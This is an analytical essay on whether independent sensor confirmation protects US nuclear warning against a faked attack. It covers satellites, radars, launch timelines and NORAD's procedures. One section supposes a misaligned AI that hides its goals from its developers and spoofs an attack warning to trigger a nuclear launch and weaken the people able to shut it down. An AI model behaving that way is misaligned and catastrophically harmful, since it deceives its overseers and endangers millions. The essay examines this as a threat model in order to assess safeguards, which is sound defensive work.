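# Independent sensor confirmation of a nuclear attack, and how far it protects against a faked warning

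## Why a false attack warning could start a nuclear war

The United States uses a system called Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment (ITW/AA) to monitor around the clock for missiles heading to North America. It links sensors, processing centres and communications lines in a chain that ends with the president. The system detects missiles mainly with satellites, which sense the infrared light of rocket exhaust, and ground radars, which pick up echoes from objects in flight. The military expects both kinds of sensor to report an attack before it treats the attack as real. This practice is called dual phenomenology, where "phenomenology" means the physical effect that a sensor detects.

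Independent confirmation matters because a president might launch nuclear missiles in response to a warning. The United States can launch its land-based missiles before the first incoming warhead lands, but it cannot recall them. If the warning were false, the war's first nuclear explosions would come from American missiles striking the supposed attacker, which would then retaliate with a real attack.

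### Missiles and minutes

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is launched from land, usually from an underground silo, and can reach another continent. Its engines burn for only the first few minutes, after which the warheads coast through space and fall towards their targets. The flight between Russia and the United States takes about half an hour. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that collects declassified documents, describes a Cold War study in which analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas expected satellites to give nearly 30 minutes' warning of a Soviet ICBM attack. In the early 1960s, radars without satellite support gave about 15 minutes' warning.

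A submarine-launched ballistic missile flies in the same way, but the submarine can fire from much closer to the target. In *No Launch on Warning*, Phillips quotes a parliamentary committee's estimate that missiles from American submarines off Norway could reach Moscow within fifteen minutes. In one scenario that Pentagon analysts examined in 1981, Soviet submarine missiles began to hit American command and communications systems three and a half minutes after the first missile broke the surface.

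These numbers are old, but the flight times should still be roughly right because they depend on distance and gravity. The time people and machines need to respond may well have changed.

Four things have to happen while the missiles are in the air. Sensors detect the launch. A military command makes an attack assessment, the formal judgement on whether North America is under attack, based on sensor reports and other information. The president decides how to respond. Then launch crews receive the order, check that it is genuine and carry it out.

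The crews' part is the easiest to estimate, and it determines how much time is left for everything before it. The McDonnell Douglas analysts allowed four minutes to transmit and decode the order and another eleven for the crews to act on it, a total of fifteen minutes, or half of an ICBM's flight. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for the Minuteman (the American ICBM) and later a persistent critic of its alert posture, told the National Security Archive that the analysts were mistaken and that a launch took three minutes at most. His figure would reduce the total to at most seven minutes, which is consistent with a 1975 study at the research organisation RAND that put Minutemen at high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

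Subtracting the seven minutes from a thirty-minute flight leaves 23 minutes for detection, assessment and decision. By Phillips's account, commanders would have at most 20 minutes to confer, reach the president and get an answer. A submarine missile with a fifteen-minute flight leaves eight minutes for detection, assessment and decision. In the Pentagon's worst case no time remains, and the analysts concluded that no combination of systems and procedures was fast enough.

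The president gets only part of the remaining time. Burr (2001) estimated in *Launch on Warning* that President Carter would have had about three to seven minutes to decide during one false alarm if his national security adviser had not learned of the error just before calling him.

### Launch under attack

To "launch under attack" is to launch nuclear weapons after warning of an attack but before the first incoming warhead explodes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, added the term to their dictionary of military terms at the end of the 1970s, defining it as a launch that follows tactical warning and comes "prior to first impact". "Launch on warning" means the same thing in American military usage, and according to the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs defined the two terms identically during the Cold War.

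Phillips notes that military spokespeople have at times denied a policy of launch on warning while affirming one of launch under attack, as if the latter meant waiting for an explosion. Blair adds, however, that senior commanders with authority to act without the president had instructions to wait for confirmation of an attack, and that the Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and ICBMs, called that delayed response "launch under attack". Still, by the dictionary's definitions, an official who denies launch on warning but affirms launch under attack has not ruled out launching on a warning.

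Planners wanted the option to launch on warning because silos cannot move. By about 1970 many of them expected Soviet missiles to become accurate enough to destroy Minuteman missiles in the ground, and launching on warning would get the missiles out before they were hit. The possibility of such a launch might also deter an attack. Harold Brown, later Carter's secretary of defense, thought it would make an attack on the silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. The option entered the American nuclear war plan in October 1979, over the objections of many insiders. Paul Nitze, an arms negotiator with hawkish views, had called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. Fred Iklé, who directed the government's arms control agency under President Ford, thought it prone to accident. A 1978 Pentagon study granted that a president could decide in a few minutes but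 held that policy should not require it. William Odom, an officer on Carter's White House staff, wrote in autumn 1979 that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that the ICBMs were under attack, and that the American missiles would in any case mostly be heading for silos the Soviets had already emptied.

The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) says that the United States maintains the capability to launch during a nuclear attack but does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy for a credible response, because its forces "are postured to withstand an initial attack". It also says that in the most plausible scenarios there would be time for full deliberation. The department's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) contains nearly the same sentence. It adds that, under the president's new guidance, the president remains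 the sole authority over nuclear use and the department is to go on reducing "any potential pressure to launch nuclear forces while under attack".

No formal posture review has followed. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) explains that the second Trump administration chose to hold a less formal "nuclear strategy review". When the officials in charge previewed it in August 2026, the association reports, they emphasised tactical weapons and limited options. They also said that declaratory policy, the public position on when the country would use nuclear weapons, would not change. The association's account does not mention launch under attack, so the 2024 wording appears to stand.

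Not relying on an option is a weaker commitment than giving it up. President Reagan's officials used similar wording in the early 1980s. Their directive ruled out relying on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", and they wanted Soviet planners to remain in "strong uncertainty" about the American response. That ambiguity may help deter an attack, but it also leaves open the possibility of provoking a launch with a faked warning, because a president who believes the warning can act on it before anything has exploded. The warning is shown to be false once the predicted time of impact passes without an explosion, but a launch under attack has to happen before then.

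### False alarms and spoofed warnings

A false alarm is a warning of an attack that is not happening, caused by accident, nature or error. A spoofed warning is one that someone or something has fabricated on purpose. The two might look exactly alike on a screen. On 9 November 1979, a computer in the American warning system failed, and a reserve machine took over while it was running a war-games tape. Commanders saw what Phillips describes as a massive attack on a realistic path from Russian launch sites. This was a false alarm, but it would have been a spoofed warning if someone had put the same picture on their screens to deceive them.

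The distinction affects how reassuring a second sensor should be. The McDonnell Douglas analysts thought the chance of a false alarm from any one warning system "negligible", and the chance of matching false alarms from two systems that measure different phenomena "infinitesimal". They may be right about accidents, but their argument assumes that two false alarms would match only by coincidence. A deceiver can try to make the two reports agree, and can also choose the moment. Nitze's worry about a time of intense crisis therefore applies more strongly to spoofed warnings than to accidental ones, because accidents can happen at any time, while someone who wanted a president to believe in an attack would wait until the president half expected it.

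For the same reason, a good record of handling accidents is weaker evidence of protection against a faked warning than it might seem. Phillips collected 20 mishaps that might have started a war if the officers had been less alert or had worse luck. In each case, the officers faced a malfunction or a misunderstanding, which, unlike a person faking an attack, cannot adapt when people begin to doubt it.

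### Why an AI might fake an attack

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers train such systems instead of specifying their goals directly, and they cannot yet reliably tell what goals the training has produced. A capable system might therefore develop an aim that conflicts with theirs and hide it while they could still correct the system or switch it off. For almost any such aim, the people and governments able to switch the system off would be an obstacle, and a nuclear war would be a crude way to weaken them.

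If an AI did want to set off nuclear weapons, seizing them looks harder than faking an attack. To seize them, it would have to get past guards, codes and crews, or what the Department of Defense calls "multiple layers of control". A faked attack would not have to defeat those layers, because the president would give a genuine order with valid codes, and the crews would carry it out as trained. Safeguards against unauthorised launch offer little protection here, since the launch would be authorised.

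Keeping a person in charge of the decision is also not enough, because that is the person the AI would be trying to fool. American policy goes somewhat further by promising a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as for those that carry it out. This should mean that people between the sensors and the president have a chance to notice that something is wrong. How likely they are to notice depends on what information they can check and what they can compare it with.

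A serious objection to this scenario is that the AI's motive looks weak. A nuclear war would wreck the power stations, chip factories and data centres that an AI needs to keep running. An AI that planned ahead would have reason to avoid such a war, at least until it could manage without human industry. The scenario seems more plausible if the AI's goal does not depend on its own survival, if it expects enough equipment to survive somewhere, or if it misjudges how far the war would spread. The scenario is hypothetical, and its probability is hard to estimate.

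The scenario is still a useful test because much of the analysis also applies to human deceivers. In July 2026, a group of Nobel laureates and policy experts convened by the Vatican issued the Rome Declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association reports that they recognised a need to prevent "the malicious use of artificial intelligence in cyber operations" and attacks on critical nuclear infrastructure. In that case people would be directing the AI, but the officer looking at the screen would face much the same problem.

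### Single points of failure

A single point of failure is a component, person or channel whose failure or capture is enough to defeat a whole safeguard. These points are easy to overlook because a system can have many parts and still depend on one of them.

Phillips reports that on the night of 24 November 1961, every line went dead between the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command and NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command responsible for air defence and warning. This cut the headquarters off from the radar stations that watched for Soviet missiles. The lines, some of them commercial telephone circuits, followed several routes that were supposed to be independent. General Thomas Power, the commander, had to decide whether the cause was enemy action or a chance failure of every route at once. Bomber crews across the country started their engines. The alert ended only after headquarters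 reached a B-52 bomber that happened to be flying near the radar station at Thule, in Greenland. Its crew contacted the station and reported that there had been no attack.

All the routes ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a small fire had cut them. Adding another line through the same building would have made the system look safer, but the fire would have cut that line too. The bomber's radio helped because its signal did not pass through that station.

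Counting sensors or lines is of little use without tracing where they meet, since each meeting point could be a single point of failure. Dual phenomenology needs this check, as do two other safeguards proposed alongside it. Under the first, the United States and Russia would share early-warning data so that each could check an alarm against the other's sensors. Under the second, a country would launch only after a nuclear detonation. For each of the three safeguards, we need to know which single points of failure it would remove and which it would leave in place for an AI trying to fake an attack.

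## What infrared satellites and ground radars each detect

Infrared satellites can detect a ballistic missile only while its engines burn, and distant ground radars can detect it only once it has climbed high enough. The satellites therefore report first, and the wait for the radar report uses up part of the time available for a decision.

### The heat of the exhaust

For about fifty years the United States watched for missile launches with Defense Support Program (DSP) satellites. *Missile Warning Systems* (2003), a chapter in the military textbook AU Space Primer, explains how they worked. Each satellite sat in geosynchronous orbit, about 22,000 miles (35,000 kilometres) up, where it circled the Earth once a day and so stayed over the same region. Three satellites could cover most of the globe.

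The satellite spun once every ten seconds. Its telescope pointed slightly off the spin axis, so each turn swept an array of more than 6,000 infrared detector cells across the visible face of the Earth and a little past its edge. When a cell passed over a hot source, it produced a signal proportional to the source's brightness. The satellite digitised the signal and sent it to a ground station, where computers picked out possible launches and a crew evaluated them before releasing a report.

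A single sweep shows only a bright dot. If an engine burns for three minutes, the detectors sweep over it about 18 times, and the dots form a track. The start of the track gives the approximate launch point, and its direction gives the missile's heading. Brightness and burn time, which vary between rockets, roughly indicate the type of missile. Thick cloud can hide the exhaust until the missile has climbed above it, so the track may begin after launch.

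The dot disappears at burnout, when the missile's engines stop. The missile's later path depends almost entirely on its position, speed and direction at that moment, so analysts can calculate roughly where it will land, but the effect of small measurement errors grows over the rest of the flight. A missile that travels 9,000 kilometres has a burnout speed of about seven kilometres a second, and an error of one per cent in that speed moves the predicted impact by nearly 400 kilometres. A prediction that rough can show that a missile is heading for the northern United States, but it may not show whether the target is a missile field or a city. The satellite also cannot count the warheads that the missile releases after burnout.

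### The echo of the warhead

A radar sends out a pulse of radio waves and times the echo. An echo from 3,000 kilometres away takes a fiftieth of a second to return. The direction of the beam shows where the object is in the sky, and repeated measurements show how fast it is moving and which way.

Only gravity acts on a warhead as it coasts through space, so a short stretch of radar track is enough to work out the rest of its path. Operators can calculate forward to find the point and time of impact, and backward to find the launch point and time, which should match the place and minute at which a satellite detected a plume. Agreement between the two sensors can therefore mean much more than two simultaneous alarms, because they measure different parts of one path and those parts have to fit together.

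The American warning radars are phased arrays, which steer their beams electronically instead of turning a dish. According to the AU Space Primer, the radars on the east and west coasts had two faces, each with about 1,800 active antenna elements, that together covered a 240-degree arc. They could shift their focus in milliseconds, while a dish might need up to a minute to turn. They could detect an object the size of a small car at about 3,000 nautical miles (5,600 kilometres), the limit of their beams' reach. A warhead is smaller, so it has to be closer to be detected. Echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, so an object that reflects a sixteenth as much has to be at half the distance to give an equally strong echo.

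The horizon usually limits a radar's range more than its power does, because radar beams travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth curves away beneath them. At 5,600 kilometres, an object would have to be more than 2,000 kilometres up to be above the horizon, and an ICBM on a normal path reaches only about 1,300. A radar in North America or Greenland, however powerful, cannot detect a missile launched from a silo in Russia until the missile rises above the horizon.

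This is why the radars stand around the edges of the continent and beyond them. A 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, gives their locations. The analyst Peter Hayes obtained a redacted copy, and his summary, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes 2026), lists six sites ("NUDET" stands for nuclear detonation). The radars at Thule in Greenland, Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales in England face the Arctic to detect missiles crossing it. Those at Cape Cod in Massachusetts and Beale in California face the oceans to detect missiles from submarines. The sixth, at Cavalier in North Dakota, faces north over Hudson Bay. It began as part of an anti-missile system and is now used partly to work out what kind of attack is coming.

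### Two timelines

When a radar first detects a missile depends on where both are. Textbook orbital mechanics gives a fair estimate of this time for typical cases.

An ICBM flying 9,000 kilometres on the path that needs the least energy takes about 30 minutes to reach its target. It would come into view of a radar beneath that path, 5,000 kilometres from the launch site, about eight minutes after launch. Thule is roughly that far from the Russian missile fields west of the Urals and in the southern Urals. This estimate assumes that the radar cannot use the lowest three degrees of sky. A missile that had its full speed from the start would come into view after six and a half minutes, at a height of about 900 kilometres, but a real one takes a few minutes to reach that speed, which adds about a minute and a half.

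By the same calculation, a submarine-launched missile that flies 3,000 kilometres in about 15 minutes towards a target close to a coastal radar would appear on that radar about five minutes after launch. In both cases, the table allows two minutes for the radar to establish a track and for its crew to check it. It also subtracts the seven minutes that the launch crews may need.

| Event | ICBM | Submarine-launched missile |
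|---|---|---|
| Satellites first report | minute 1–2 | minute 1–2 |
| Engines burn out | minute 3–5 | minute 2–3 |
| Missile rises into the radar's view | minute 8 | minute 5 |
| Radar confirms | minute 10 | minute 7 |
| First impact | minute 30 | minute 15 |
| Time left after confirmation | 20 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Time left once launch crews have their seven minutes | 13 minutes | 1 minute |

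These estimates assume convenient geometry, and a real attack could leave less time. A missile on a lower, flatter path stays below the horizon longer. Radars in the early 1960s gave 15 minutes' warning, which would put confirmation of an ICBM attack at minute 15 and leave eight minutes instead of 13. Modern radars should do better, but how much better depends on how long the operators take to be sure.

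Even so, the difference between the two columns is large enough that it would remain even if the figures were well off. Waiting for radar confirmation of an ICBM attack takes about eight minutes and still leaves time for a short conference, but in the submarine case it uses up nearly all the available time. The pressure to act on satellite warning alone would therefore be greatest when the missiles seemed to come from close by.

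### Why two satellites are not two kinds of evidence

A single satellite can measure the direction of a missile's plume but not its distance, so analysts have to estimate the distance by assuming how a missile of that type climbs. If a second satellite sees the same plume from elsewhere, the two lines of sight cross at the plume's position. A series of these "stereo" measurements gives the missile's position and speed in three dimensions, which reduces the error that would otherwise grow after burnout.

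Hayes reports that under the military's 2011 rules for warning of shorter-range missiles, DSP satellites earned the top rating for an area only if all of it had stereo coverage.

Stereo viewing also removes some false alarms. Sunlight glinting off a cloud is bright only from certain angles, so a satellite in a different place would probably not see it. A faulty detector on one satellite would not affect the other. But both satellites respond to heat, and an intense fire on the ground gives off heat that both can detect. In 2011 a single mission control station in Colorado combined the infrared data, with other stations in reserve, so an error there could look like agreement between two satellites.

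Dual phenomenology supplements infrared detection with radar, whose echoes do not depend on heat. Strategic Command therefore rated its infrared and radar coverage separately. According to Hayes, each system counted as "green" if it covered at least 75 per cent of the area from which a threat might come. If each missed a different quarter of that area, both would still be green, but half the area would lack either infrared or radar coverage.

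The second source can also be the flash of a nuclear explosion instead of a radar detection. *Bolt Out of the Blue*, a War on the Rocks article by Frank Nuño, who worked on nuclear command, and Vaughn Standley, who worked on detonation sensors, pairs an infrared track with the flash at the end of it. These are also two physical effects, but the flash arrives too late for anyone who wants to launch before impact.

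### What can mislead each sensor

Every sensor has to distinguish a missile from its background, which the 2011 instruction says can include the aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. The instruction says that operators can reduce the rate of mistaken reports, but that they will then miss some real events. It also states that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

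Infrared sensors can react to anything hot or bright. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the DSP satellites detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions. Aircraft using afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the jet exhaust, can also trigger the sensors. Reflected sunlight is a problem because its position changes with the hour and the season, so a patch of cloud that was harmless yesterday may trigger them today.

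Radars also pick up many thousands of satellites and pieces of old rockets, so operators have to match each echo against a catalogue. Meteor trails and the Moon can reflect radio waves too, and the new radar at Thule detected the Moon in 1960. Other transmitters can interfere with reception.

Most of these causes affect only one type of sensor. A forest fire returns no radar echo from space, and a dead satellite has no burning engine for infrared sensors to detect. If the infrared satellites report a hundred launches because of sunlight on clouds, the radars should detect no missiles ten minutes later. This is the basic case for dual phenomenology as protection against natural error, and it seems strong.

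There are two exceptions. The aurora glows and disturbs radio waves, so a solar storm could interfere with both kinds of sensor at once, although the disturbances would be unlikely to imitate matching missile tracks. The more important exception is a real rocket, launched for a space mission or a missile test. It has a plume and returns a radar echo, so both sensors can report correctly when there is no attack. Such events are routine. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missiles on a quiet shift at the Colorado control station, and hundreds in a day during some recent wars. Two sensors can establish that a rocket is in the air and where it is going, but people must still judge its purpose and whether it carries a nuclear warhead.

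### Weapons without a usable second signal

The 2011 instruction defines warning coverage as the ability to provide "dual phenomenology detection of ICBM and SLBM [submarine-launched ballistic missile] launches". For physical reasons, the definition does not extend to other weapons.

A cruise missile is a small pilotless aircraft that flies low, and its jet engine is far dimmer than a rocket. Because of the horizon, a radar at ground level can detect an object 100 metres up only within about 40 kilometres. A bomber at ten kilometres comes over the horizon about 400 kilometres away, still a small fraction of the distance at which the same radar could detect a warhead in space. The early-warning satellites have sometimes picked up aircraft, and Hayes mentions a special project to exploit infrared data on Soviet Backfire bombers, but this is not yet a dependable signal. He calls it "dubious"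 whether the system can give early warning of cruise missiles and drones.

The missing signal matters less than it might seem for bombers, because they need hours to cross an ocean, other radars can detect aircraft, and fighter pilots can go up and look. A cruise missile launched from a ship or submarine near the coast allows less time, but a 1,000-kilometre flight at airliner speed still takes about an hour.

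Ground radars detect hypersonic glide vehicles later than they detect ballistic missiles. Satellites detect the rocket launch, but the vehicles then descend and glide through the upper atmosphere instead of coasting high above it. A glider at a height of 50 kilometres comes over a radar's horizon only about 800 kilometres away. At five kilometres a second, it would cover that distance in less than three minutes. The radar would still confirm the attack through a second physical effect, but probably too late to inform a decision.

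### The American fleet in late 2026

The satellites on duty belong mainly to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), which followed DSP. SBIRS combines large geosynchronous satellites with sensors on satellites in long, elliptical orbits, which give a better view of the far north. The last geosynchronous satellite launched in August 2022, according to the launch tracker OutRocket's *USSF-57*. Albon reports that the final two DSP satellites took part in a manoeuvring exercise in early September 2026, after which the Space Force moved them to a graveyard orbit.

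The Space Force is buying their intended successors, a set of geosynchronous and polar satellites called Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR), but they are late. *Space Force's first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (Albon, 2025) reported in June 2025 that the first launch had slipped. The satellite was nearly ready, and Breaking Defense's *First Next Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025) quotes government auditors who blamed a crowded launch schedule for the new date of March 2026 at the earliest. That date has also passed, and OutRocket now lists the launch for 2027.

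The larger change is a move to many small satellites in lower orbits. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes a plan for at least 300 to 500 satellites in low Earth orbit, with another group to follow in medium orbit (*Can DOD's Ambitious New Missile Threat Tracking System Deliver*). The low-orbit satellites that watch for missiles are called the Tracking Layer. GAO says the low-orbit satellites complement the existing ones, but SmallSat News (2026) says the Tracking Layer is to replace systems like SBIRS by the end of the decade. The forecast launch of the first six medium-orbit satellites has been delayed until the budget year that began in October 2026 (Defense Daily, *Forecast Launch of First Six Epoch 1s Delayed Until Fiscal 2027*).

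More satellites should provide more stereo views and better tracking of gliders, which is much of the reason for building them. The new satellites also detect infrared light, so they will not add a second physical effect. If gliders replace ballistic warheads, the United States could have much better infrared tracking but less useful confirmation from radar.

The radar network has changed more slowly. Two southern radars closed in 1995, but the AU Space Primer named the same six sites in 2003 that the instruction named in 2011. By 2011 the Air Force had upgraded Thule, Beale and Fylingdales to guide missile defences, without changing their warning function, and it later made the same upgrade at Clear and Cape Cod.

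### A nuclear explosion in space

Independent sensors can still fail from the same cause. The clearest physical example is a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere, which could both damage satellites and obstruct radars, though by different means and at very different speeds.

Most of the damage to satellites is gradual. *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (Petersen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of a one-megaton explosion 500 kilometres above the South Atlantic on some 13,300 satellites in low orbit. In the model, X-rays from the explosion disabled 2.9 per cent of the satellites immediately. The radioactive debris then released electrons, and the Earth's magnetic field trapped many of them in a belt that the satellites crossed repeatedly. The accumulated radiation dose had disabled 25 per cent of the satellites after one day, 78 per cent after three days and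 98 per cent after a week.

Tripling the satellites' assumed tolerance for radiation only delayed the losses, and 97 per cent of the satellites were disabled by day 15. The location of the explosion mattered more. When it was over parts of the Indian Ocean and Indonesia, the electrons hit the atmosphere elsewhere as they travelled round the Earth, and no lasting belt formed.

The 98 per cent figure is not a forecast for warning satellites, because Petersen and colleagues gave every satellite the same tolerance, an average for a fleet they assumed was nine-tenths civilian. A military satellite built to the lower of the two hardness standards they considered could absorb more than seven times that dose. It is uncertain whether the Tracking Layer will have such protection. In July 2024, Albon reported in *Space Force mulling nuclear protection for missile-tracking satellites* that SBIRS was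 hardened against nuclear effects and that Next-Gen OPIR would be too. The officer in charge of buying the sensors acknowledged that the Space Force had so far focused more on tracking difficult targets than on hardening the new low- and medium-orbit satellites. It had begun studying the options.

Distance also protects the present geosynchronous satellites. Philip Citowicki, in the Lowy Institute's *Moscow's scorched-orbit option*, points out that the radiation belt stays at altitudes too low to reach them, and he calls the higher orbits "the hedge". X-rays weaken with the square of distance, so at geosynchronous orbit they would have less than one per cent of the strength of the model's threshold for losing a satellite. One low explosion should therefore leave SBIRS working, although an attacker could still strike the geosynchronous satellites separately. The country will lose this protection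 if it retires its high satellites and relies on lower ones alone.

A nuclear explosion disrupts radars sooner than satellites, but radars also recover sooner. *Radio and Radar Effects*, a chapter in Glasstone and Dolan's standard handbook on nuclear weapons, explains that radiation from the fireball and debris ionises the air, knocking electrons loose from its atoms. Those electrons can absorb or bend radio waves. The severity depends on the height and power of the explosion and on the radar's wavelength. The physicist Theodore Postol estimated that a radar like the one at Cape Cod could not search the sky behind such an explosion for tens of minutes. That is about as long as an ICBM's flight, and Postol (2022) notes that an attacker could use the effect to screen incoming missiles.

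In the first half-hour, leaders would probably still have infrared reports from high orbit but might have no radar confirmation for part of the sky. A week later the radars would be working again, but unhardened satellites in low orbit would have failed or be failing. If those satellites were by then the only infrared source, leaders would have to rely on radar alone, and another explosion could obscure that too.

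Governments have begun to treat such an explosion as a practical possibility. The United States said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, and Russia denied that it planned to put one in space. According to *'Pearl Harbor in space'* (The Irish Times, 2026), German media reported in November 2026, based on leaked intelligence, that Russia was planning to launch a nuclear warhead into orbit. The German government said there was no immediate threat. A war-gaming report found that the United States has no tested response to a nuclear detonation in space, according to *US 'not prepared' to respond to nuclear attacks in space, report says* (Livingstone, 2026).

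While the radars work, an empty radar screen is good evidence that a satellite alarm is false. Once commanders believe that an explosion has blinded the radars, an empty screen is almost no evidence either way, and they must either wait for confirmation that may not come or accept a warning from one kind of sensor.

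## How sensor reports become a declared attack

Sensor reports of an attack on North America become an official finding only when the commander of NORAD judges that an attack is under way. DeGering (2016), in *What is NORAD's Role in Military Cyber Attack Warning?*, explains that the commander gives this formal assessment to the American president and the Canadian prime minister. The value of two kinds of sensor therefore depends on how their reports reach the commander, and on what the commander and the president may do when only one kind has reported.

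The most detailed public guide to the process is SI 534-16, the 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analysed. Strategic Command released it in 2018. Hayes thinks the basic design still applies, but warns that a newer instruction may have replaced it and that the computers and communications may have changed. At least one detail has changed since 2011, when the satellite operators reported to Strategic Command and NORAD. Under Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a directive to the Space Force units that run the sensors, they report to US Space Command's missile warning centres and NORAD.

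### Detection, discrimination and notification

If a missile leaves a silo in Russia, an infrared satellite picks up the plume, and its data go to the mission control station in Colorado. The first task is to detect the launch against the background. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the warning system for the Senate after two false alerts. According to their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), detection worked partly by comparing each infrared signature with those of earlier Soviet missiles.

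*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a Navy lieutenant's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, estimated that a brief first report came within 30 seconds and a fuller one, with the launch point and direction, came a minute and a half later.

The next step, discrimination, is working out whether the missile threatens anything the system protects. Marsh allowed another 30 seconds for it. Under the 2011 instruction, a missile counted as a threat if it might endanger North America, the area within 100 nautical miles (185 kilometres) of its coast, Hawaii, or American forces, interests or allies. The instruction put planned American and Canadian launches in a separate category.

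Notification means sending the result to the command centres, by computer or by voice. The system sends each message over a fast ordinary route and over a slower route built to survive an attack. A computer at the receiving end deletes the second copy so that one observation is not counted twice.

Radar crews go through the same steps with their own data. No setting removes all anomalous reports, so some will reach the warning centre, where people have to recognise them.

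### Correlation and confidence

At the warning centre, computers and officers compare reports from different sensors to see whether they describe the same event, a process called correlation. *Command and Control (C2) and Data Handling*, a description of the system in 1997 from the office of the National Security Space Architect, shows that infrared and radar messages passed through the same message router to the same correlation computer, and that the results went back through the router to the other command posts.

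The commander also had information from sources other than satellites and warning radars. According to Marsh, NORAD's complex under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado had several specialised centres in the 1980s. One telephoned the sensor sites to ask whether a report was valid, and another checked the report against more than 4,000 known objects in space. Other centres reported solar activity and relevant intelligence, such as notice of a missile test.

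The commander's assessment then went to the president with either low or high confidence. The commander could have at least low confidence if a sensor site confirmed a report and the reported launch and impact points closely matched NORAD's data. High confidence required confirmation from more than one "family" of sensors, which is what Marsh meant by dual phenomenology.

A telephone call to a sensor site is a weaker check than a second kind of sensor, because if the site's sensor is wrong, the crew may sincerely confirm the error. The call should expose a false report that arose on the way to NORAD, since the site's own screens will be clear.

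Strategic Command's coverage ratings are also useful during an alarm. Coverage was rated green if it reached at least 75 per cent of the threat area, yellow from 25 to 74.9 per cent, and red below 25 per cent. The infrared and radar ratings together determined warning coverage. A missing radar report is good evidence against a satellite warning when radar coverage is green, provided the missile's path does not run through a gap in that coverage, but it is little evidence when radar coverage is red.

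If the data lines or Cheyenne Mountain's computers fail, sensor crews read out their data by voice in fixed formats, a backup procedure called "voice tell". The instruction also sets timelines for voice reports if both main stations that process satellite data are lost. These procedures replace missing data, but officers may not think to use them when the data keep arriving and look normal. The telephone calls that Marsh describes are more useful against a false report because officers make them while the computers still appear to work.

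The 2011 instruction also provided a backup for the commander. NORAD's commander assessed only attacks on North America, while regional commanders reported on attacks in their own areas. If the responsible command was "unable" to make an assessment, Strategic Command took over. This protects against losing a commander, but it does not obviously help if the commander is present and mistaken.

The arrangement weakens another safeguard. Hart and Goldwater recommended that the people who judge whether the country is under attack be separate from those responsible for responding. Strategic Command runs the nuclear forces, so if it takes over the assessment, one headquarters does both jobs.

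### The conferences

When a report looks threatening or ambiguous, the command posts confer. In 1980 the four command posts were NORAD, the Strategic Air Command, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and an alternate centre in Maryland. Hart and Goldwater describe three levels of conference.

A missile display conference brought together the duty officers, any of whom could call one. It ended when NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. If a threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They could order early steps to protect the forces, such as preparing aircraft for take-off. A missile attack conference brought in all the senior personnel, including the president. Nobody had convened one by 1980, and Marsh reported the same in 1985.

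The names have since changed to "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences in the 2011 instruction, but the practice seems to have survived. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2007) required any improvements to nuclear command and control to ensure "adequate conferencing".

In Marsh's model, the first conference can begin about two and a half minutes after launch, before radar detection, which comes between five and a half and nine and a half minutes after launch. If the radar is slow, NORAD's commander can still convene the next two conferences with a low-confidence assessment.

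Marsh calculated how much decision time the president would lose by waiting for radar confirmation, allowing three minutes to carry out a launch order. For an ICBM with a 30-minute flight, the president would have 20.5 minutes to decide without waiting and 17.5 minutes after waiting for a slow radar. For a submarine-launched missile with a 12-minute flight, the president would have 2.5 minutes to decide after confirmation from a quick radar. If the radar was slow, confirmation would come half a minute after the deadline for giving the order.

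Marsh expected any president "with peaceful intentions" to wait, but also thought that a submarine attack might force a decision on low confidence. A warning from one kind of sensor could therefore reach the president, although a persuasive one would normally need both kinds.

### What the conference counts measure

Marsh's thesis includes NORAD's conference counts for 1977 to 1983, taken from an Air Force letter dated February 1984. Hart and Goldwater give the same figures for 1979.

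| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

Routine conferences were the most common and the least alarming, and their number is mostly a measure of workload. Officers held them for events other than threatening or ambiguous launches, and when someone moved or reconfigured a sensor in a way that might produce unusual data.

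Later writers have sometimes made the routine conferences sound more alarming than they were. *Let's go No-LOW*, an article on launch on warning, cites a Center for Defense Information count of 20,784 "false indications of missile attacks" from 1977 through 1984. Subtracting Marsh's routine total leaves 2,988 for 1984, which is close to the routine counts for the years just before. The center's figure is therefore probably the number of routine conferences. The center also reported that more than five per cent of the indications, or at least 1,040, needed a second look. That would fit Marsh's 999 conferences on possible threats plus another year's worth.

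The number of conferences on possible threats rose almost sixfold between 1977 and 1983. Marsh attributes the apparent growth in alarms to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria from the Joint Chiefs for calling a conference, so the rise does not show that the system became six times as error-prone.

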